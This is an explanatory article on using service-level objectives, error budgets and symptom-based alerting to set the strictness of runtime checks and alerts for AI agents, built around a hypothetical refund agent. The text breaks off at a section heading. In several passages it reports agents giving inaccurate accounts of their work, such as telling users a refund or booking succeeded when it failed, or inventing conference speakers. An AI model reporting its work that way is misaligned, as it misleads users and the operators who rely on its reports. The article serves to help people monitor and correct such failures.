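# Service-level objectives and error budgets for setting the strictness of AI agent alerts and checks

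## Agents, runtime checks and the terms of site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is a method of running software services. Engineers set an explicit target for how often a service may fail, count failures against it, and alert someone only when the service is at risk of missing the target. Google developed the method for its own services, where a status code usually shows whether a request failed. Failures are harder to detect in AI agents, because an agent can finish without any technical error and still get the result wrong.

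An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions of other software that let it read or change records. A program, often called a harness, executes the tool calls and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and harness as one unit for testing, and notes that mistakes can compound because each step builds on the results of earlier ones.

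The running example is an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. It receives 200 tasks a day, or 6,000 in 30 days, and its operators want 95% of them to end correctly. A task covers everything from the customer's request to the final outcome. All the numbers about this agent are invented.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent first reads the request and identifies the customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the policy text for a simulated retail agent, which gives a fair picture of the rules such an agent must follow. The agent must find the customer's record by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. It then looks up the order in the shop's database, which returns the items, delivery status and payment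 method.

Next the agent applies the shop's policy to decide whether the order qualifies, how much to refund and to which card. Before changing any record, it has to list the details of the action and wait for an explicit "yes". It may transfer the customer to a human only if the request is outside what it can do. Finally it calls the refund tool, which moves the money, and tells the customer that the refund has been made. A mistake before that call does little harm because no money has moved.

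A runtime check automatically tests an agent's output or action while the agent works. It can let the action pass, stop it, or hand it to a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes checks on inputs, tools and outputs. An input check could turn away a message unrelated to an order. A check on the refund tool could compare the order number and amount with the shop's records before the tool runs, and an output check could examine the reply before the customer sees it. The guide also describes pausing for human approval, as when a support agent's order-cancelling tool waits until someone approves the call. Where several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

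In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind for customer-service agents. The check is needed because a well-formed refund call can still break the shop's policy. Their program stores every record that the agent has read in a structured list, the ledger. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, such as a refund, the program tests the call against rules written as code. The 12 rules for retail test, for example, whether the order belongs to the authenticated customer, whether a return concerns a delivered order, and whether the refund goes to a payment method that appears in the records. The program then either allows the call, removes it and returns the broken rule to the model, or blocks the action outright.

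The results were good in retail and mixed elsewhere. With the model Kimi K2.5, the share of successful attempts rose from 57.5% to 70.6% in retail but fell from 90.8% to 76.5% in telecom. The comparison tested the ledger and the check together, so these figures don't separate their effects. They are still a reason to measure how a check affects outcomes before assuming it helps.

An alert is a message to the agent's operators about the condition of the service, whereas a runtime check concerns one action in one task. If a check sends the kettle refund to a support employee, that employee decides whether to give one customer a refund. An operator who receives an alert decides whether to roll back yesterday's change to the agent's instructions or switch the agent off for the evening.

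Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines an alert as a notification for a human to read, which a system pushes to a pager, an email address or a ticket queue. A page requires immediate action, even at night, while a ticket can wait for working hours. For the refund agent, a payment system that has rejected every call for half an hour warrants a page, and a slow rise in complaints about one product category probably warrants a ticket. Google's *Introduction* to the same book uses "alert" only for the urgent kind and lists tickets and logs as separate categories, with logs read only when something else prompts someone to look. Here, "alert" covers both pages and tickets.

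### Failures that raise no error

Some failures produce an explicit error. For example, when the payment system takes too long to respond, the refund tool returns a timeout, which the harness can count without any refund-specific logic.

Now suppose the customer has two recent orders and the agent refunds the wrong one. The lookup and the refund call both return success codes, and the customer receives a polite confirmation. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong result that raises no technical error. The idea is older than language models. Google's monitoring chapter separates explicit errors from implicit ones, such as a web server returning its success code with the wrong content. According to the chapter, equipment at the edge of the system can catch explicit errors, but only an end-to-end test can detect wrong content.

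The agent's own account of its work is poor evidence either way. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent tells the user that the flight is booked, but the task has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. In a benchmark, a program can check this. The customer-service tasks discussed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) come with a correct final state of the database, which the program compares with the agent's result. This method requires someone to write down the right answer beforehand, which nobody has done for the customer with the cracked kettle.

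Agents can also fail silently in ways that a conventional server does not. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines tools that return a wrong result without an error message. In its tests, an unguarded agent gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time, and a prompt telling the agent to inspect each result barely helped. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied failures in a personal-assistant agent that had been running since March 2026 with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. Wu considers failures most dangerous when the system produces an error and the language model turns it into fluent, plausible text for the user. In the refund agent, the refund tool might return an error while the customer is told that the money is on its way. Wu's evidence comes from a single system, so it shows that the pattern occurs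 but not how common it is elsewhere.

### Strictness that nobody chose

Operators can respond to silent failures by adding checks. Every check has a strictness, meaning how readily it fires, which depends on its threshold, its coverage (which actions it examines) and what happens when it fires. Alert rules have a strictness too. For example, a rule might page someone after five refund errors in an hour, a threshold that somebody chose or copied.

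Developers can easily copy a check's strictness from its documentation. Many checks produce a score between 0 and 1 and fire above some threshold. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* includes a sample configuration with a threshold of 0.7 for a check that looks for claims unsupported by reference documents. *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a check for harmful content with a default of 0.5. The *Guardrails API Reference* from Fiddler, a vendor of such checks, explains that a lower threshold catches more real problems but also stops more sound work. Fiddler includes default thresholds in its examples and tells customers to adjust them. A developer in a hurry may well leave them unchanged, and the refund agent then runs at a strictness that someone else chose without knowing what a wrong refund costs this shop.

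Defaults also determine what happens when a check fails to run or finds a violation. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the company's guardrails library by default treats a check that fails to run as one that found nothing. A misspelt model name in the configuration would be enough to leave the refund agent running with a check that never fires. (The library calls this setting "fail-safe"; the alternative, which raises an error, is "fail-secure".) When a check on a tool does find a violation, the default is to reject that call and let the agent continue, and a developer has to change a setting to halt the run. For cybersecurity work, by contrast, OpenAI recommends that developers "fail closed", so that nothing proceeds if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The more lenient approach may be right for a refund of $8 but is hard to defend for one of $8,000.

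Making every check as strict as possible doesn't solve the problem, because strict checks can leave tasks unanswered. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* also tests a guard that examines every tool result and re-checks a failed one once. With faults in 25% of cases, the guarded agent answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without a guard. Whether that reduction justifies leaving a third of the tasks unanswered depends on how many wrong answers the operators can tolerate, a limit that has to be set outside the guard.

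### Indicator, objective and error budget

Site reliability engineering provides a way to state that number. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the practice, recounts in Google's *Introduction* that he joined the company in 2003 to run a production team of seven engineers and organised it as a software engineer would. He wanted to end the conflict between developers, who want to release new features, and operations staff, who want the service to stay up. These goals conflict because changes to a running system cause roughly 70% of outages. Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016) described the practice for readers outside the company in *Site Reliability Engineering*, and Google's engineers followed with a more practical workbook in 2018. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) later published a completely rewritten second edition of the first book. The core terms below come from the 2016 book and the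 2018 workbook.

A service-level indicator (SLI) is the measured share of events that were good. Google's workbook chapter *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing good events by all events because the result always falls between 0% and 100%. For the refund agent, each task is an event, and a good event is a task with a correct outcome. If 5,760 of 6,000 tasks ended correctly, the SLI is 96%.

A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for an indicator over a stated period. The refund agent's objective is 95% over 30 days. The target must include a period because an agent can fall below 95% on one day and still meet it for the month.

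The error budget is the number of failures that the objective allows:

error budget = (1 − objective) × number of events = (1 − 0.95) × 6,000 = 300

The agent may therefore fail 300 tasks in 30 days, an average of 10 a day, and still meet its objective. If a faulty update produces 60 wrong refunds in one afternoon, it uses a fifth of the month's budget. The speed at which failures use up the budget is called the burn rate. The budget also depends on the number of tasks, so a quiet month of 4,500 tasks would allow only 225 failures.

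In Treynor Sloss's account, a team may spend its error budget, the failures it is permitted, on anything it likes as long as it doesn't overspend. The natural use is to make changes. The operators of the refund agent could try a new model, or loosen a check that keeps stopping sound refunds. A team has a budget only if its target is below 100%, and Google's reasons for setting one there only partly apply to agents. Google argues that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions, because no user can tell 100% availability from 99.999%. But a customer can tell whether the right refund arrived, and at 95% one in twenty tasks goes wrong. The argument from cost does apply to agents, since each further step towards perfection costs more and a team that is allowed no failures can't change anything.

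People often confuse the objective with a service-level agreement (SLA), which is a contract with users that attaches consequences to a missed target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests asking what happens if the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an objective. Honeycomb's *Service Level Objectives (SLOs)*, the documentation of a monitoring product, blurs the distinction by describing an objective as often being an agreement between a provider and its customers. Suppose a company runs the refund agent for the shop and owes the shop a rebate whenever fewer than 90% of the month's tasks end correctly. The 90% target belongs to the agreement. The company's own objective of 95% is stricter, which gives its engineers room to fix a problem before the company owes a rebate.

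In one respect, the practice fits agents less well than its vocabulary suggests. Most of its standard indicators measure whether a service responded and how fast. Google says all systems should track correctness too, but that meeting a target for it is usually not the job of reliability engineers, since correctness tends to depend more on the data than on the infrastructure. For the refund agent, correctness is almost all that matters. Suppose that in 30 days the harness records 40 timeouts and tool errors, and another 400 tasks end in wrong refunds that raise no error. An indicator based on error codes would show 99.3%, with 260 failures left in the error budget. With the wrong refunds counted, the figure would be 92.7%, and the agent would have exceeded its budget by 140 failures.

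## The argument for alerting on user-visible failures

Site reliability engineers page someone when users are suffering a failure or are about to, and leave most internal irregularities for working hours. They generally advise against setting an alert on everything unusual inside the agent, such as every failed tool call, overlong reply, or shift in how often the agent transfers customers to a human. An operator might set such alerts after discovering 400 wrong refunds that raised no error.

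### Symptoms, causes and anomalies

A symptom is a failure that the user or another affected person experiences. For example, the customer with the cracked kettle receives no refund, or the shop pays for a return that its policy excludes. A cause is whatever produces the symptom, such as an outdated returns policy in the agent's instructions. An anomaly is any departure from expected internal behaviour, whether or not it harms the outcome. An order lookup that usually takes one second but takes nine today is an anomaly, even if the customer gets the right refund.

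Causes of failure and anomalies only partly overlap. An agent that follows an outdated policy behaves exactly as it did yesterday, so a monitor for unusual behaviour won't detect the problem. A slow lookup is unusual but may cause no failure.

According to Google, monitoring should show what is broken (the symptom) and why (the cause). In one of its hypothetical examples, anyone can read private content because a software release dropped the access rules. The same problem can be a symptom to one team and a cause to another. For example, slow database reads are a symptom to the team that runs the database and a cause to the team whose website depends on it. Similarly, a payment system outage is a symptom to the payment team and a cause to the refund agent's operators.

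The definition of a user-visible failure also has to cover failures that are about to happen. *Alerting on SLOs like Pros*, an account of alerting at the music-streaming company SoundCloud, defines a symptom as something that "actively or imminently impacts the user experience". It reserves paging alerts for symptoms that are also urgent and actionable.

### The premises

Rob Ewaschuk worked out much of the case for this practice while he was a site reliability engineer at Google, after seven years of being on call for its services. As Ewaschuk, in *My Philosophy on Alerting*, puts it, users don't care whether the database servers are down. They care whether their queries fail. Google's monitoring chapter grew out of his essay, so the two amount to one line of thinking and don't support each other independently. The argument runs as follows:

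1. People answer alerts less reliably as the share of false alarms grows.
2. Most anomalies never harm the outcome, so most alerts on anomalies are false alarms.
3. An alert on a symptom catches the failure whatever caused it, including causes that nobody foresaw.
4. A page should therefore follow a symptom.

Ewaschuk also argues that operators need an alert on the symptom in any case, because they can't list every cause. An alert on a known cause then mostly duplicates the symptom alert, and both need tuning. He adds that a cause often doesn't produce the symptom that supposedly must follow. For example, a database server may be down because someone is replacing it, or other servers may have taken over its requests.

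### False alarms and human response

Hospitals have studied this problem for longer than software companies because monitors in intensive care sound constantly. Researchers call the result alarm fatigue. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) lists reduced responsiveness and slow reactions as its potentially dangerous consequences.

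*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, cites estimates that 85–99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that responding to alarms takes 35% of a nurse's working time. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from sensors that measure blood oxygen and pulse. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, which suggests that many didn't reflect a lasting deterioration in the baby's condition. A short alarm can still be accurate, so the figure is better evidence of the burden on staff than of inaccuracy.

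*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing the alarm, ignoring it, responding late or switching it off without investigating counted as ineffective. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before an intervention based on an alarm-management manual and to 46.93% afterwards.

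So trained staff responded inadequately to most alarms, even where missing one could be fatal. But the study tested a manual and did not vary the share of false alarms, so it can't show that false alarms caused the poor response. The closest evidence for that claim is second-hand, from *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (AF is alarm fatigue), which cites earlier work in which fatigue increased as the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%. Fatigue is a plausible reason for missing alarms, but measuring fatigue isn't the same as measuring missed alarms.

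The same mechanism seems likely to affect people who operate software, since someone who found nothing behind the last nine alerts has less reason to hurry for the tenth. But the hospital percentages are useless as forecasts for an operations team, because the working conditions are too different. A nurse on a ward hears alarms from several machines, can often see the patient, and knows that many alarms will stop by themselves. An on-call engineer gets far fewer alerts, sees only what the monitoring system displays, and may be asleep when one arrives.

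Google reports that the objective for Bigtable, its internal database service, was once based on average performance, which the slowest 5% of requests lowered. Engineers received emails as performance approached the limit and pages once it crossed the limit, both in large numbers. They spent their time sorting through alerts for the few that mattered, and often missed the problems that affected users. The team worked on the underlying performance, switched off the email alerts and temporarily adopted an easier target, based on the 75th percentile of response time. Google says that backing off in this way led to faster progress towards a better service.

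The Bigtable story supports the claim about attention, though it is one team's recollection without counts. It also suggests that having an objective isn't enough to prevent alarm fatigue, since the alerts that overwhelmed the team already came from a service-level objective. If the refund agent currently gets 90% of tasks right, an alert set to fire whenever it falls below 95% will fire every day, and its operators will learn to ignore it.

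There is even less evidence about which alerting arrangements work best. In *Reduce toil through better alerting*, Davidovič and Beyer (2019), who both write from experience at Google, concede that teams have built their alerting mostly on "opinion and conjecture".

### Anomalies that end well

Large services are designed to tolerate faults. SoundCloud notes that a mid-size site runs on hundreds or thousands of servers, and one or two of them are almost certain to be down at any time. Waking someone for each failure would make no sense, because the remaining servers handle the traffic.

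For an agent, the closest equivalent is a failed tool call that succeeds on the second attempt. For example, an order lookup times out, the harness or the model tries again, and the customer gets the right refund. The log shows a timeout that had no visible effect on the customer.

Suppose the refund agent makes five tool calls per task, or 30,000 in 30 days, and 600 of them (2%) fail on the first attempt. Retrying fixes 560, but the other 40 each cause a task to fail. The earlier count included these 40 timeouts and tool errors, plus 400 wrong refunds that raised no error.

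An alert on every failed call would fire 20 times a day, and only one alert in 15 (7%) would point to a customer with a problem. Ewaschuk considers an alert "broken" if it is accurate less than half the time, and thinks even one with 10% false positives deserves another look. Alerting on every failed call would also miss all 400 silent failures, which make up 91% of the total. Making the alert more sensitive would add false alarms without catching any of the silent failures.

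These proportions are invented, and operators need their own logs to find out how often a retry rescues a task. Someone or something also has to check the outcomes, because an anomaly is harmless only if the outcome was right. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but a timeout on the refund tool leaves it unclear whether the money moved. If the first call paid the customer and the retry paid again, the log shows only an error followed by a success, so the double payment is a silent failure.

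Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google similarly report in *AI in SRE* that statistical anomalies in noisy production systems don't always mean that users are affected. A detector can easily mistake a new feature or an ordinary shift in traffic for a failure. Almost all of the refund agent's internal measures would look anomalous in the first week of January, when people return unwanted presents.

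### Causes that nobody foresaw

Someone has to think of a cause before a team can alert on it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues criticize conventional monitoring because teams add alerting rules in reaction to past trouble, so the rules detect the kinds of failure the team already knows. An alert on the share of wrong refunds doesn't require anyone to predict the cause. It would fire if wrong refunds rose because the shop changed its returns policy, a supplier renamed a product category, or a new version of the model read "two weeks" as ten working days.

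In the rewritten edition of the SRE book, Beyer and colleagues strengthen this premise with a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. Alerts on component faults don't fire when every component works as designed but the combination produces the wrong result. For alerting, Google's web page for the new edition refers readers to older material: a chapter of the first book, the workbook's chapter on objectives and the 2019 article by Davidovič and Beyer.

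That article qualifies the rule. Davidovič and Beyer think that strictly dividing alerts into good symptom alerts and bad cause alerts makes engineers anxious about how to classify each one, so they replace the division with a hierarchy. Reactive alerts, at the bottom, fire when an objective is in immediate danger. Proactive alerts, above them, warn of approaching trouble, and investigative alerts, at the top, flag unusual states that may or may not matter. Their example of an investigative alert resembles the retried tool call. A server program restarts now and then for no known reason, but retries or spare capacity keep the traffic flowing. A team should add the upper layers only once the lower ones work well, and drop them first when there are too many alerts. It might also send investigative alerts only during business hours.

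Eidelman (2022), in *Why Focus on Symptoms, Not Causes?*, argues for alerting on symptoms despite the objection that causes come first and so give earlier warning. He says that alerts on causes would overwhelm the team, and that software should handle a known cause automatically instead of calling someone. He makes an exception for limited resources that are running out, such as capacity or a quota, where automation isn't always possible.

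Ewaschuk makes the same exception and gives example thresholds. A team might page someone when usage exceeds 80% of a quota and will reach the limit within four hours at the last hour's rate of growth. If growth is slower and the limit is four days away, the team can open a ticket instead. The refund agent's operators would want such a rule for their spending limit with the model provider, because customers notice nothing until the limit is reached, and then every request fails.

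Ewaschuk also allows an alert on a known cause whose effect is too small to see among other failures. In his example, a service succeeds 99.99% of the time, and a recurring event makes 0.001% of requests fail. This exception probably matters more for agents, because their tolerated failure rate is hundreds of times higher and hides correspondingly larger problems. If 300 failures a month are permitted, a fault that sends five refunds to strangers' cards would go unnoticed in the total. Google makes another exception for security audits of very narrowly defined components, the only case where it accepts an alert just because something seems odd.

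### Failures without a timely symptom

The argument depends on failures soon becoming visible to someone who will react. Web users notice within seconds that a page won't load, but a customer whose refund went to an old card may not notice until the next statement, and one who received $80 instead of $8 may never mention it. The shop loses the money and might discover the overpayment when an accountant reviews the quarter. Operators who wait for user-visible symptoms could lose money for months because of one careless edit to the agent's instructions. This is a more serious problem for the argument than the early-warning objection, because the retries and spare servers that protect a website do nothing about a wrong answer.

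A case from the consultancy Thoughtworks shows how such a failure looks in practice. A healthcare analytics platform let insurance analysts put questions to an agent in ordinary language, and the agent turned each question into a database query. A clinical reviewer asked for readmission rates since January 2024 among Medicare Advantage members with congestive heart failure. (Medicare is the American public health insurance for older people, and Medicare Advantage is the part of it that private insurers run.) The agent returned a reasonable-looking number with three mistakes behind it:

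- It covered members of Original Medicare as well as Medicare Advantage.
- It used an outdated grouping of diagnosis codes, which left out newly added codes for heart failure.
- It started the period a year too early.

The query ran without error, and the platform's end-to-end evaluation missed all three mistakes because the output looked plausible. When Thoughtworks traced the request, it found faults in two layers owned by different teams. The clinical definitions were out of date, and the data lacked the labels needed to tell the two types of plan apart.

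Thoughtworks wrote this account of its own work, doesn't name the client and uses the case to introduce a method it recommends. The case also isn't an example of the worst outcome, since the reviewer spotted the mistakes and the account mentions no long delay. But it does show that detection depended on a reader who knew roughly what the answer should involve. An analyst without that knowledge could have put the number into a report, and the system wouldn't have flagged it.

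Thoughtworks concludes that teams should test reliability at the level where failures occur. For each layer between question and answer, the team writes down what must be true, how to measure it, how much deviation to accept, who owns it and what happens if it isn't true. For diagnosis codes, for example, the grouping must match the officially approved revision, with no missing or retired codes. If it doesn't, the system blocks the affected view and notifies the clinical data team.

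This puts tests on causes throughout the system, but it conflicts less than it seems to with the advice to watch outcomes. The evaluation that failed checked whether the query ran and whether the answer seemed plausible, not whether it was right. A test on the code grouping can also block a stale definition without waking anyone, and the repair can wait until morning. But Thoughtworks's advice addresses a problem that is often missing from the argument for alerting on symptoms. A reviewer who recalculated the readmission rate from the same stale codes would have repeated the agent's mistake and approved it, so checking outcomes only helps if the check draws on something more reliable than the agent did.

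### Judging outcomes and keeping anomalies on record

Operators can answer this objection by looking for failures themselves instead of waiting for users to report them. They can compare the results of finished tasks with the shop's policy and records, and count a wrong refund as a failure before anyone complains. The comparison needs a judge (a model, a rule or a person), and the failure count has to allow for the judge's mistakes. Even so, judging finds failures considerably sooner than waiting for customers to see their card statements, which might take a month. If 400 of 6,000 tasks end in silent failures, someone who checks 30 randomly chosen tasks a day can expect to find two wrong refunds on the first day.

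For an agent, a "user-visible" failure should therefore mean one that harms a user or the shop, and it should trigger a page whether or not the person harmed has noticed it yet. This fits Davidovič and Beyer's advice for teams whose objective-based alerts miss trouble. If more than one or two of a team's last ten incident reviews concern such trouble, they advise the team to resist adding more proactive or investigative alerts. In their view, either the indicator leaves out something the business cares about, or the team is too quick to call something an outage. For the refund agent, adding alerts on slow lookups would not make up for an indicator that counts only error codes.

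Complaints remain a useful second source. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system that uses a language model to filter and group user feedback from social media, support channels and product forums, then writes a report on each probable outage. They credit it with cutting the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. They also argue that the effort of submitting feedback screens out noise. For refunds, that effort would skew the sample toward customers who received too little, since those who received too much have no reason to write in. An operator who relied on complaints would therefore conclude that the agent tends to refund too little.

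Anomalies then become records for diagnosis. A page that reports too many wrong refunds doesn't explain them, and Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026), in *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, criticise alerts built on threshold metrics for this lack of guidance. Ewaschuk's remedy is to include in every page about a symptom a short list of the cause rules that are currently firing. In his example, a page reports that 10.7% of responses over three minutes were errors, and the list below it includes an unavailable part of the user database. The refund agent's page might report that 9 of the last 40 judged refunds were wrong, and add that someone edited the returns policy three hours ago and that lookup retries have doubled. The noisy retry rule would then add a line to this page instead of waking someone by itself.

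Some anomalies need attention even when no symptom has appeared. A steady rise in retries makes the agent slower and more expensive, and may eventually cause failures. Ewaschuk would put such a trend into a ticket or a daily report, as long as a named person has to deal with it, because he has seen teams send alerts to a mailing list and then ignore them. If a single action could do severe harm, a check has to stop it beforehand, because a record or a page would come too late.

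Google has recently gone back to alerting on anomalies, this time to supplement its objective-based alerts. Malesevic and Heiser explain in *AI in SRE* that a fixed threshold is hard to set for cloud products because customers use them in very different ways. Google's reliability engineers therefore also use a model that learns each service's regular behaviour and raises an alert when the service departs from it. Other AI agents group these alerts, add context and resolve many of them without human help. Malesevic and Heiser expect engineers to have far fewer alerts to review, but they give no measurements.

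This is compatible with the original argument, which rests on the limits of human attention, because software can read 20 failed tool calls a day without getting tired. The risk is now that the screening agent dismisses the one anomaly that mattered, which is itself a silent failure. The refund team could look for such mistakes by checking how many of the wrong refunds its judge finds had a recorded anomaly that the screening agent dismissed.

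## Defining a failed task and choosing the tolerated failure rate

Before counting wrong refunds, the operators have to agree on what to count and what makes a refund wrong. Google distinguishes the specification of an indicator, which is the outcome that matters to users, from its implementation, which is a way of measuring that outcome. For the refund agent, "the share of tasks that end as the shop's policy requires" is a specification. Comparing a daily sample of tasks with the shop's records is one implementation, and having a model read every conversation is another. The two methods produce different errors, and the operators can recognise those errors only if they have settled the specification first.

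### Calls, steps, tasks and conversations

Operators could count failures at any of several levels in an agent's log. A task contains model calls and steps (a step is one action, usually a tool call), and one conversation with a customer can contain several tasks.

Conference slides from Bloomberg (2025) describe a 99.9% objective for a service that runs language models, measured at the lowest level, the individual call. A call counts as good unless it returns a server error code. This suits a team whose users are other programs waiting for a response, but a team can learn almost nothing about refunds from it. *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (Pan, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent platform that meets an objective of this kind every quarter for a year while support tickets rise by 40%.

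Counting steps measures the agent's work more closely but still misses wrong answers. Sentry's *AI agent tradeoffs* (2026) describes an assistant that helped conference visitors plan their schedules. When its developer asked for famous speakers, the assistant called a tool that returns only the conference's subject tracks. It then said that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage, and added a person who doesn't exist. Because the tool call worked, a count of steps would record a success, even though the assistant failed the task by inventing the answer.

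The refund agent's 30-day results differ greatly from level to level. Suppose it makes six model calls per task, and customers raise the 6,000 tasks in 5,000 conversations. The tool errors and wrong refunds are the same as before.

| Unit | Number in 30 days | What counts as a failure | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 36,000 | A server error | 18 | 0.05% |
| Step | 30,000 | An error on the first attempt | 600 | 2% |
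| Task | 6,000 | A wrong outcome | 440 | 7.3% |
| Conversation | 5,000 | At least one task with a wrong outcome | 400 | 8% |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a failure, and part from the denominator alone. If each of the 440 failed tasks contains one fatal mistake, dividing by 30,000 steps gives a failure rate of 1.5%. The operators would appear to beat a 95% objective comfortably, even though the number of customers who received the right refund had not changed.

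Adding up failures from several levels causes a different error, which is counting one problem more than once. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, warns that a log can record the cost of one turn both on the model call and on the agent run that contains it, so a sum over both counts the money twice. Similarly, a lookup that times out and never succeeds can count as a failed step, a failed task and a failed conversation, even though it affects only one customer.

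The task is usually the best unit because it corresponds to something a customer wanted. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that when agents delegate work to one another, the task's progress and its escalation to a human become part of what the service promises, because such work runs for a long time and keeps its state, unlike a web request that gets a single response.

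Counting failures per conversation works well if people typically pursue one goal in each. Otherwise, an agent scores worse when its customers make many requests. If it succeeds at 95% of tasks, it completes a conversation with five independent tasks without a failure only 77% of the time.

The operators also have to decide which tasks to count in the denominator. Bloomberg's slides divide good events by *valid* events, and the refund team can reasonably leave out test messages and requests that the customer withdrew. Abandoned conversations need more care because some are failures. If a customer gives up because the agent asked for the same email address three times, excluding that task would make the success rate look better than it is.

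### Deciding the hard cases

Suppose a customer wants a refund on a jacket bought 90 days ago, the policy allows 30 days, and the agent refuses. The task succeeded because the policy requires a refusal. But operators have to judge refusals as carefully as payments. An agent that refused everyone would score 100% if every refusal counted as a success, while counting every refusal as a failure would give operators a reason to make the agent pay claims it should reject. Checking the shop's database isn't enough, because a correct refusal and a crash both leave the records unchanged. The customer must also have received the decision and the right reason for it. Similarly, a transfer to a human is a success if the request is outside what the agent can do, and a failure if the agent should have handled it.

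A right answer can arrive too late to be useful. Arthur's *Agent Reliability SLAs* (2026) treats a correct answer after 30 seconds as a failure if the user expected it in five. It recommends timing the agent's whole run, because the time per model call doesn't show how long the user waits. For a refund, which may take a bank days to process, 30 seconds hardly matters. The simplest solution is to count a late refund as correct and its lateness against a separate time objective.

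Google suggests setting several thresholds for such an objective, for example 90% of requests within 100 milliseconds and 99% within 400, because a service can meet a single threshold even when a few requests are very slow. The refund team might aim to finish 90% of tasks within two minutes and 99% within ten. It also needs a cut-off, perhaps 24 hours, after which an unfinished task counts as failed, because a task that hangs forever would otherwise never be counted.

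A task doesn't count as failed if the agent repairs its error before it affects anyone. A typical example is a lookup that succeeds on the second attempt. But if the agent refunds the wrong card and corrects the payment only after the customer complains two days later, the task has failed, because the customer had to notice the mistake and ask for the money. The log should still include repairs, since they take time and money.

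A wrong answer that the user accepts is still a failure if a rule fixes the right answer. For example, a customer who receives $80 instead of $8 may give the agent five stars. A correct refusal is not a failure, even if it makes the customer furious. The user's acceptance is better evidence when no rule exists. Honeycomb's *So We Shipped an AI Product. Did it Work?* (2023) describes users who pasted fragments of code into a tool meant for questions in plain English, and sometimes marked the resulting query as helpful. Honeycomb's engineers had never imagined this use, so they had no better standard than the user's opinion.

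Some failures harm customers or teams outside the conversation. If the agent refunds a stranger's order to the user, the task has failed even if the user is happy. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. The customer might still get the right refund while everyone else who depends on that service suffers. A task should therefore count as good only if it doesn't harm the shop, other customers or other systems. Harms as serious as exposing home addresses need their own limit outside the error budget.

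The operators can test their definition by having two people apply it separately to the same 50 tasks. If the two people disagree about four tasks, the definition probably needs another rule, and a model used as a judge would have had to guess on those four.

### Separate objectives for separate behaviours

In a refund conversation, the outcome should be correct, and the reply should match the records, arrive in time and be polite. These are probably better measured separately than combined into one quality score.

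Grafana Labs' *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?* (September 2026) recommends choosing the few behaviours that matter for a particular agent and giving each its own measurement and error budget, rather than combining them into one score. Its examples are groundedness (whether the material given to the agent supports the answer), fulfilment of the request, toxicity, latency and cost. An agent can base every statement on that material and still be slow, or give the right answer at three times the reasonable cost. Grafana reached this view while building its own agents.

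Grafana has a commercial interest in this advice, because more measurements mean more use of the monitoring tools it sells. Grafana Labs' *How to build a trust platform for your agent* announces that the company is making its internal tool for watching and testing agents available to its cloud customers. Arthur, another vendor, gives the same advice. The arithmetic is easy to check, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting either company.

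Suppose the refund agent's results over 30 days are as follows:

- 92.7% of tasks have the correct outcome.
- 99% have a reply that matches the records.
- 98.6% finish within ten minutes.
- 99.8% have an acceptable tone.
- 99.9% expose no private data to the wrong person.

The average is 98%, so the agent looks excellent against a target of 95%, even though it has exceeded its budget for wrong outcomes by 140 tasks. The average also barely changes when performance gets seriously worse. If the number of tasks that expose private data rose from 6 to 60, the average would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

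A stricter alternative is to count a task as good only if it passes on every behaviour. This doesn't hide failures. If no task fails in two ways, the failures add up to 10% and the score is 90%. But operators can't tell from the score what went wrong, and a curt sentence counts as much as a leaked address. With separate objectives, the team could tolerate 5% wrong outcomes and 2% late ones, and see which budget is running out.

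One mistake can use up part of two separate budgets. For example, if the agent misreads an order, the refund and the reply are both wrong. Each additional objective also requires separate judging and adds another chance of a false alarm. Google recommends at most five types of indicator, covering the functions most critical to users.

Each behaviour then needs a clear pass or fail. Grafana allows a judge to rate an answer from one to five if the operators set a minimum passing score, such as four. If 85 of 100 replies score at least four and another ten score three, the same replies have a pass rate of 85% with a minimum of four and 95% with a minimum of three. Arthur would avoid scales, because a model that rates from one to ten may give the same conversation a four on one run and a six on the next. A direct question such as "Does the amount in the reply match the amount refunded?" leaves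 less room for such variation.

### Choosing the target

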